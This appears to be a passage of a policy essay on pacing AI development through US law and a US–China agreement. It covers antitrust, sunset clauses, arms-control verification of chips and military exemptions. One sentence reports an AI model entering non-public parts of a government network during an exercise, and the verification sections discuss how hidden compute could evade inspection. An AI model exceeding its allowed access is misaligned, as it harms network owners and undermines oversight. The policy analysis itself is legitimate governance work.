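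Evaluators are also vulnerable when their access depends on a company's pledge. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has employee-like access to Anthropic, but another commenter on the AI Futures Project post pointed out that the company can withdraw it. A company can cooperate while the findings are harmless, then narrow access once an audit would delay training. A law like the one for bank examiners would remove that choice.

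Lifland and colleagues think the government could require pacing today with little preparation. A commenter who set out the law in detail disagreed, because no statute mentions training runs or shares of compute. The president would have to stretch the Defense Production Act, which Congress wrote to increase factory output, or the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. In 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the emergency powers act does not authorise tariffs. A comment thread is weak authority, but the argument fits the court's recent direction. A government can still act before its legal authority is settled, as the hold on Anthropic's models in the summer of 2026 shows, but a court or the next president could end such an order quickly.

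One commenter expected a new bill to take four to six years to become an enforceable rule. Another replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, as it did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Both could be right if supporters prepare a bill now and Congress passes it after the next serious incident. The bill should set the limits itself, because leaving them to an agency would add a year or two and give companies more chances to sue.

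A statute also has to work under officials who don't want to enforce it. Congress could fund the inspectors with fees on AI companies, as it does for national bank examiners, so that a later Congress could not cut their funding through the annual budget. Amodei would let states go further than the federal law, which would leave some protection if Washington stopped enforcing its own.

### Why companies cannot simply agree

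On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. They argue that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow development, and that this makes their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their main evidence is that the companies' leaders publicly supported Amodei's proposals on the day he published them. They trace the coordination to the employees' July statement.

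The suit may fail, because public support for an idea is weak evidence of a conspiracy. It could still make cooperation risky, because companies that lose antitrust cases pay three times the damages. The plaintiffs don't object to companies asking Congress for rules. They also don't object to a company slowing down on its own, which the laboratories say is impractical. But on the plaintiffs' reading, the law forbids the agreement that would make a slowdown practical.

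Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said "there is no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst quoted by Mowshowitz, suggests using section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which protects companies from antitrust claims when they follow an agreement the government has approved. The federal disaster agency used it in 2020 to let suppliers coordinate deliveries of medical equipment. Using it for AI would require the administration's approval, and the president has called the danger a hoax.

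A statute that set the same limit for every company would avoid the problem, because companies would be obeying a law rather than making a deal. It might also win over some opponents of an exemption. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have sponsored a bill that would require developers to submit advanced models for federal risk evaluation.

### An end date or a standing rule

A slowdown law is harder to end if it has no sunset clause, or expiry date, because its opponents then have to pass a repeal instead of just blocking a renewal. A contested bill normally needs 60 of the 100 senators, a House majority and the president's signature, whether it renews a law or repeals one. An evenly split Senate would therefore leave a permanent slowdown law in place but let one with a sunset clause expire.

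The federal assault weapons ban ended this way. In 1994 its supporters accepted a ten-year limit to get it through Congress, and an early version passed the House by 216 votes to 214. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add a renewal to a bill that protected gun makers from lawsuits. The bill's supporters then turned against it, and it failed by 90 votes to 8. President George W. Bush had said he would sign a renewal, but Congress never sent him one, and the ban expired that September.

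Supporters of a slowdown could instead attach each renewal to the annual defence bill, much as Congress renews the Dickey-Wicker amendment on stem cells in a spending bill.

A sunset may be the only way to get a law passed, and it makes Congress look at the evidence again, which matters if the danger turns out to be smaller than feared. But companies that know the end date can have their chips and data ready for it. One solution is to make the evaluators' access, the reporting duties and the power to set limits permanent, while each quota or waiting period lasts only until companies pass a published safety test. Congress could also guarantee a recorded vote each year on ending the limit, so that opponents have a regular chance to end it but have to do so in public.

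### Who would defend the law

In *Reforms at Risk*, Brown University political scientist Eric Patashnik argues that the large American reforms that lasted broke up the old arrangement of interests and put a new one in its place. Airline deregulation did this, because new airlines and their passengers depended on the open market. By contrast, the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988 charged better-off retirees a surtax for insurance that many of them already had, and Congress repealed it 16 months after passing it, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government.

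The procurement reforms of the 1990s, which made it easier for federal agencies to buy goods, fall in between. They won supporters among new technology suppliers, but the old interest groups survived and Congress kept chasing scandals. Kelman, who led the reforms under President Clinton, reviewed this part of the book in *How to sustain reforms* (2008).

In an interview with the Niskanen Center, another Washington think tank, Patashnik cited research on how long federal programmes survive. In each of its first ten years, a programme has a 4 to 5 percent chance of being ended or substantially changed, and a 1 percent chance of being ended. Over two years, those chances rise to 8 to 10 percent and 2 percent. They may be higher for a slowdown, because most of those programmes hand out money and a slowdown takes it away. Patashnik says the laws most likely to fail are those that spread their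 benefits thinly and impose large short-term losses on particular groups, as a slowdown would. He would make such laws as permanent as possible, or have them last at least a decade. Laws backed by only one party are also repealed more often. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and may be tempted to pass a slowdown on their own, but they would still need President Trump's signature.

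A slowdown is more likely to last if it soon gives somebody a visible gain. The 70 percent customer quota does this better than the other designs, because businesses that used the extra computing would build products around it and would pay more if Congress repealed the quota. Auditors, security companies and safety researchers would also have work that depended on the law.

Congress could go further and give companies a financial stake in keeping the slowdown. Its 1990 acid rain law gave power stations tradable permits to emit sulphur dioxide, which had value only while the limit lasted. A laboratory that owned tradable permits to train large models would have a similar reason to defend a limit on training, but it would also have a reason to keep newcomers out.

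### Paying for the losses

Compensation can buy off opponents, but it can also keep them organised. In 1996 Congress replaced farm subsidies tied to crop prices with fixed payments that would shrink over seven years. When prices fell in 1998, the farm lobby was still organised, and Congress sent emergency money. By 2002 Congress had restored price-linked subsidies. Germany's payment to its nuclear utilities worked better because they gave up their lawsuits and prepared to close their plants.

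Lenders are the hardest group to help without making the problem worse. If they expect the government to cover their losses, they will lend more for data centres that a slowdown would leave half empty. The government could limit aid to loans made before it announced the slowdown. The cheapest protection is to let companies keep buying chips, since no realistic aid programme could replace the income lost under design B.

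Counties would need much less money. The government could replace the tax they lost on data-centre equipment with payments that shrank over several years. Germany did something similar on a much larger scale in 2020, promising up to €40 billion to its mining regions when it decided to close its coal plants by 2038. Voters who dislike data centres might object to paying counties that welcomed them.

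A gradual start would spread the losses, but if companies knew a limit would begin in a year, they could rush to train the largest models they could before then. Starting with a low customer quota and raising it each quarter would reduce this risk, especially if the quota took effect the day the government announced it.

Laboratories could be paid for other work, as the nuclear weapons laboratories were after the United States stopped testing. The government might hire them to find and repair weaknesses in hospital or power-grid software, or buy computing time for outside safety researchers. Using 100,000 chips at $2 an hour for a year would cost

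100,000 × 8,760 × $2 ≈ $1.75 billion.

That is little compared with what the companies spend on data centres, so it would not replace the profits from a stronger model. It could still keep research teams busy and give managers a contract they would risk losing. The same teams would be ready to resume training if the limit ended. That would help if the danger proved small, but it would also make repeal easier for a government looking for an excuse to end the limit.

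### Capture and abuse

The leading companies could write the rules meant to restrain them, which economists call regulatory capture. Karpf accuses Amodei of favouring rules that give Anthropic an advantage, such as making its competitors adopt tests it already runs. The quotas would favour incumbents too. A company with a billion users could easily spend 70 percent of its compute on customers, but a new laboratory with no users could hardly train at all. Exempting small developers would solve this if large companies could not hide research inside them.

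Pay could also lead to capture, because evaluators could earn far more at the companies they watch. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. IFP wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, at least $84 million a year. At $400,000 each, 210 employees would use up the $84 million, leaving nothing for computers. If the center's staff were barred from joining an AI company for two years after they left, fewer of them would move to industry, but the center would also find it harder to recruit.

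Abuse by the government is at least as serious a worry. IFP's criteria for any new policy include not creating a regulatory apparatus that officials are likely to misuse. Lifland and colleagues admit that a malicious government could abuse their risk ceiling more easily than their other designs, because the assessments are subjective. Trump banned federal use of Anthropic's products, and a president who could also block a training run could have threatened to do so in the same dispute.

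Amodei proposes a defined administrative process to stop officials from making arbitrary decisions in secret. Published tests, written reasons and a right of appeal would help. They would also give a company's lawyers more ways to delay, and a laboratory that could keep training during an appeal would escape the limit until the case ended. The law would therefore have to keep a block in force during the appeal and give the court a short deadline, perhaps 60 days, to rule.

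## Agreements and safeguards that limit the military risk

None of the domestic slowdown designs stops a rival from catching up. In the worked example, the United States kept its lead for two years only if China's progress fell to a small fraction of its present pace. An agreement that also limited China would reduce S, the security loss, more than any domestic rule could. But rival governments seldom make such agreements, and those they do make mostly cover weapons each side can count from a distance.

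### Why arms control is rare

Two rivals arming against each other could often both gain from a deal that left them equally strong and saved money. The usual explanation for why they don't make one is fear of cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that a country could remove that fear by letting inspectors in, but inspectors who check a base for banned missiles also learn how to attack it. A deal needs enough access to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side gains a military advantage and breaks the deal to use it.

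Their model shows when a deal can work without inspectors. In each period a country can secretly try to arm at a cost k. The attempt succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the other side's spies notice it with probability τ. With G for what the deal saves both countries together, and W for what the cheat gains by being newly armed instead of caught, the deal can hold if

δ [λ + τ(1 − λ)] G ≥ δλW − k,

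where δ, a little below 1, is the weight that countries give to the next period. The left side is the reward a cheat risks losing, and the right side is the expected profit from cheating.

This example uses invented numbers and leaves out k and δ. If cheating succeeds 10 percent of the time and spies catch 20 percent of the failures (τ), G must be at least 0.1 ÷ 0.28, or 36 percent, of W. If cheating succeeds half the time instead, G must be at least 83 percent of W. AI is probably closer to the second case, since a hidden team could make a large advance in a few months. If spies caught 80 percent of the failures, the requirement would fall from 83 to 56 percent, which is still demanding.

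The historical cases fit the argument. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period limited battleships, which spies could count. Cold War treaties mostly covered weapons that each superpower could monitor on its own.

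A technology with both military and civilian uses makes the problem worse. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compared 24 military technologies on two features: how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and how widely armies and businesses use the technology. Military and civilian nuclear reactors are hard to tell apart, but reactors have few other uses, so inspectors learn little else and states have accepted inspections. Navies and merchants use ships everywhere, but a warship is easy to recognise. Cyber weapons, drones and space weapons are hard to tell from civilian technology and widely used, and almost no agreements cover them. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" and put AI in it. They suggest limiting what states do with such technology instead of what they possess, although a violation would then be discovered only after the damage.

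That alternative would not slow development, but they are less pessimistic about chips than about software, since chips can be counted much as warships can. Finding out what the chips are used for is much harder, because the same data centre may serve a hospital, a bank and an air force. A treaty that capped the number of chips would therefore be easier to check than one that let companies buy chips freely but restricted training. However, the cap would also do more damage to markets and suppliers.

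Some research is more hopeful about when rivals can reach agreements. Vaynman argues that political uncertainty, such as a change of leader, can make agreement between adversaries possible, according to a summary in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026). An analysis in War on the Rocks also found that arms control is possible when relations are tense.

### Keeping the ability to resume

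The heads of the US armed services, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, supported the 1963 test ban on four conditions. They wanted an extensive programme of underground tests, laboratories good enough to keep their scientists, facilities for resuming atmospheric tests promptly, and better detection of foreign tests. Kennedy promised all four in a letter to the Senate's leaders before the vote.

The safeguards worked politically. They also solved a problem Kennedy had described a year earlier, that good scientists will not wait on standby, by giving those scientists underground tests to work on. But underground testing, the condition that pleased the laboratories most, let the arms race continue. The government also kept Johnston Atoll in the Pacific ready for atmospheric tests until Congress stopped funding it in 1993.

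An AI readiness programme could keep chips in use serving customers, store data and designs for the next model, and pay for better intelligence on Chinese laboratories. It would reduce the temptation to cheat, because a rival gains little from a head start that the other side can quickly make up. However, engineers can't know that a design for a stronger model works without running experiments, and enough experiments would amount to the research that the slowdown was meant to limit. A rival might also see the programme as preparation to break out of the slowdown.

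### Trade bans and payments

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators and aerosols that destroy the ozone layer. Members had to stop importing CFCs, and later goods containing them, from countries that stayed out. South Korea, a big exporter, joined in 1992, partly to protect its markets. Poorer members had ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 richer members paid into a fund that covered poorer members' extra costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every member of the United Nations has since joined.

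The Montreal Protocol had advantages that an AI agreement would lack. A few companies made most CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the substitutes. Scientists could also detect violations by sampling the air, which they cannot do for a secret training run. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and a year later they traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down and emissions fell.

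A trade ban would still have some force in AI, because the United States and its allies control most of the chip supply chain and could refuse advanced chips to countries that stayed outside an agreement. That would matter a great deal to India or the Gulf states, which make no such chips. China is already under American export controls and is building its own chip industry, so it would need an incentive to join. The obvious incentive would be to sell it more chips, but the United States could not take them back if the deal collapsed. Renting China computing power in monitored data centres abroad would be safer, because the owner could end the service.

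### Escape clauses with a price

Governments hesitate to sign rigid agreements because they can't predict the pressure they will face at home. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, argue that an escape clause makes agreements easier to reach and longer lasting, provided that using it carries a penalty. In simplified form, let g be what a government gains by suspending its commitment for a while, k the penalty for doing so, and V the value of staying in the agreement. The government complies when g is below k and suspends when g is above k. It prefers suspending to leaving as long as k is below V. If k is close to zero, governments will suspend all the time.

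In March 2002 President George W. Bush used the World Trade Organization (WTO) safeguard clause to put tariffs of up to 30 percent on steel, planned to last three years. WTO judges ruled in November 2003 that the United States had not met the conditions for using the clause, and the European Union prepared tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American goods. Bush lifted the steel tariffs that December, after 21 months, and the United States stayed in the agreement. The threat of European tariffs worked because it was public and the European Union was ready to carry it out.

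Under the 1992 law on nuclear testing, a single foreign test would have ended the American ban permanently, with no conditions on the United States. An AI agreement could instead allow a temporary suspension when private tests showed that a rival's model was ahead, let companies train only up to the rival's level, and require extra inspections in return. The suspension would have to last for months because training takes that long. Companies would still have the new model after the suspension ended, whereas a government can remove a tariff, so the conditions should be stricter than in trade agreements.

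### Penalties that return by themselves

The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's uranium enrichment and opened its sites to inspectors in return for relief from sanctions. Western negotiators expected Russia or China to veto any attempt to bring the UN sanctions back, so they made the sanctions return by default. After a complaint from a participant, the old sanctions would return unless the Security Council passed a resolution within 30 days to continue the relief. The United States, Britain or France could each block that resolution with a veto.

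This "snapback" could not punish the United States for leaving first. Trump withdrew in 2018, although inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, against a limit of 3.67 percent. The United States tried to trigger the snapback in 2020, but most of the Security Council held that it had given up the right by leaving.

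Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Britain, France and Germany used the snapback that August, weeks before it was due to expire, and the sanctions returned on 28 September. Russia and China refused to recognise them, and the war with Iran began five months later. The snapback had overcome the veto as designed, but by then the deal was no longer restraining Iran. The Europeans had waited partly because the snapback would restore all the sanctions at once, ending what remained of the agreement.

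Penalties in an AI agreement should therefore apply to both sides and come in small steps. The United States could license some chip sales, and China could license mineral exports, for three months at a time. Both sets of licences would lapse unless inspectors certified that both countries were complying. The two governments have some experience with short renewals, having extended their trade truce by only two months in September 2026. The threat of a lapse would be weakest just after a large delivery, when the buyer had months of supplies in stock.

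### Plan A and a draft treaty

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a detailed scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It is a recommendation, not a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote parts of the scenario, explains how two governments that expect each other to cheat could agree. The governments would control new chips at the factories, trace existing ones through sales records, and move them all into licensed data centres that both sides audit. The AI Futures Project thinks they could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. The monitoring equipment would take one to two years to develop.

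Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, described four principles to Rodriguez and Cox (2026): buy time, publish AI research, spread AI widely, and keep progress reversible. He estimated that the monitoring equipment would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars, plus 0.1 to 1 percent of the cost of each new data centre. At current American spending of $840 billion a year, that share would be $0.8 billion to $8.4 billion a year, far less than the cost of a ban on buying chips. He gives something like Plan A a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, and even if it does, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent.

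The project's answer to Iran's problem is to make the deal reversible. If the deal collapsed, both countries would destroy the data centres built since it began, so that neither could race with more computing power than it had before. But a government that had just decided to race would have a strong reason to keep its data centres. Lenders would also charge more to finance data centres that might have to be destroyed because of a foreign dispute.

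Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the bargain itself is the weak point. Plan A attracts China by sharing research and letting its companies catch up, and Washington is unlikely to accept either. Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. Algorism's *What Plan A Cannot Verify* calls the plan the best blueprint anyone has published but says its weakest link is conduct, not technology. The American withdrawal from the Iran deal supports that worry, since no inspection of Iran could have prevented it. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, which would at least show that the American limit was real.

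The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a stricter draft treaty in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the reporting threshold in Biden's order, and require monitoring of smaller ones. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a declared and monitored location. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods. Its drafters concede that it would give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and hurt financial markets, but they think racing would be worse.

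The two plans leave very different amounts of computing power outside inspection. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, so the time a run takes is

operations ÷ (chips × 10^15) seconds.

The table assumes full speed. Real runs would take perhaps two or three times as long.

| H100s outside inspection | Where they might come from | Time for 10^24 operations | Time for 10^26 operations |
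|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | The draft treaty's limit | 2 years | 200 years |
| 15,000 | The missing 1.5 percent, if a country had a million | 19 hours | 77 days |
| 100,000 | A large military data centre exempt from the rules | 3 hours | 12 days |

By this estimate, the chips that Plan A missed could train a model of the size that worried regulators in 2023. The project calculates that a hidden effort with those chips would still need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. A research programme does require much more than one training run, and the declared projects would have about 65 times as many chips. But nobody can test this calculation, and under Plan A the hidden team could read everyone else's published research.

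### What inspectors could check

Inspectors could start counting AI chips as soon as they are allowed into data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes visits to count the chips and install cameras that show whether any are removed. Neither step needs new technology. Factory records would help establish the total number, since TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025).

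Nobody can yet reliably check what a rival's chips are computing. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think inspectors could do so within a few years if governments made a serious effort. They would need special equipment in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides had checked.

One design would also limit what inspectors learn. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, devices on the network cables record the traffic between chips, and the operator commits to those records in advance. Inspectors then choose samples at random and rerun them on computers with no outside connection. If 1 percent of the records were false, 300 samples would expose at least one false record with a probability of

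1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent.

The results could show whether the operator had told the truth, without giving the inspectors the model or the customers' data. This would ease the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. Neither country has to trust the other's chips. But developers are still working on prototypes. Cankaya reported in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that they had mostly agreed on a minimum product and were finalising the overall design.

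Governments also have to decide which claims they want to check. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists some that a deal might need to cover, such as whether a company is using only tested models for its AI research. Some verification tools can check several claims and others only one, so the tools' developers are asking governments and companies which claims matter most.

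Sampling declared work can't detect undeclared chips, a better training method that exists only in researchers' notes, or a stolen model on a storage drive. To find these, inspectors would depend on spies and on employees willing to report their employers. The United Nations brief recommends protecting such whistleblowers, but a protection that works in California would be hard to guarantee in a Chinese laboratory.

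### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China are much further from a limit than these designs suggest. They agreed to hold talks on AI during Trump's visit to China in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi came to Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (Wu, *China and the US agree*, 2026). The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China calls them the AI dialogue.

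A direct line between Washington and Beijing could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. In June 2026 an OpenAI model in an internal exercise entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If such a model entered a Chinese ministry's network, Beijing could easily mistake this for an American attack. But as of mid-November neither government had said who would staff the line, what counts as an incident or what should happen after a warning. The line would also work only if both sides answered it, and China declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

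Before November's summit in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi used the summit to call for closer coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such an agreement limits behaviour, as Vaynman and Volpe recommend, and leaves both countries free to develop any model they like. Bessent added that American laboratories needed to keep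 their lead.

Chinese officials speak of cooperation in broad terms, while Chinese scholars tend to be more cautious. One Tsinghua University scholar called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and preferred narrow steps such as technical exchanges on safety tests and joint exercises, according to AI Safety in China. Even modest talks have gone wrong. At a 2024 meeting in Geneva, Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. IFP recommends using the new dialogue to prepare verification measures. This would be useful even without a treaty, because verification equipment takes years to develop and a crisis may leave only weeks to negotiate.

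### Exempting the armed forces

Exempting the military is the quickest way to win its support for a slowdown. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for defence or national security. An American exemption would probably soften the Pentagon's opposition, as the 1963 safeguards did, and would reassure a president who fears falling behind China.

A country can also use a treaty's exemption to hide the activity that the treaty forbids. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 lets countries keep dangerous germs for protective purposes and has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Western governments learned its scale only when scientists defected around the end of the Cold War.

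Military sites exempt from an AI slowdown would be the ones most worth inspecting. A military data centre with 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 12 days at full speed. Companies would have a strong incentive to move their largest runs into defence contracts, and some of what they learned would end up in their commercial models. China would assume that the United States was doing this, whether or not it was, and could do the same.

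A narrower exemption would let the armed forces run existing models without limit and adapt them to military tasks, but keep the training of stronger models under the common rules. The training rules would do little harm in a short war, when commanders need more copies of the models they already have. The armed forces would object most to the limits on training models for hacking, where a stronger model quickly makes attacks more effective. Congress could allow limited training for hacking, with a fixed number of chips.

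The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets a member demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site, including a military one. The host may cover sensitive equipment and switch off computers before the inspectors enter. By 2025 no member had demanded such an inspection. AI inspectors would need to see the computers themselves. American auditors with security clearances could at least tell Congress whether an exempt data centre was training a stronger model, but their word would not convince Beijing.
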